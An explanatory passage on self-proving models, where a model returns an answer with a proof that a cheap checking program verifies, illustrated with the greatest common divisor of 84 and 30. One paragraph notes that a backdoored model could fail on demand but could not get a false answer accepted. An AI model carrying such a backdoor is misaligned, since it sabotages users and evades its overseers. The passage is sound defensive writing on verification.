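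The main example is the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. For 84 and 30, a model might output 6, with the numbers −1 and 3 as proof. The user checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 must also divide this sum, so it can't be larger than 6. The user doesn't have to search for the divisor or know anything about the model.

More complicated problems may need an interactive proof, in which the model answers random questions from the checking program. Developers can train a model on examples of accepted proofs, or reward it whenever the checking program accepts its proof.

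The error rate matters much less for a self-proving model, because when the model fails, the user gets no answer instead of a wrong one. The developer can test the model to estimate its success rate, which is the share of inputs on which it gives a correct answer and an accepted proof. The checking program is sound for every input, including those an attacker chooses. A backdoor could still make the model fail on demand, but it couldn't get a false answer accepted except with the small probability that the checking program allows.

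Self-proving models require a precise definition of a correct answer and a proof of correctness that takes less computation to check than the answer takes to find. Greatest common divisors have both, but the claim "This message should be blocked" has neither as long as the correct label depends on a reviewer's judgment.
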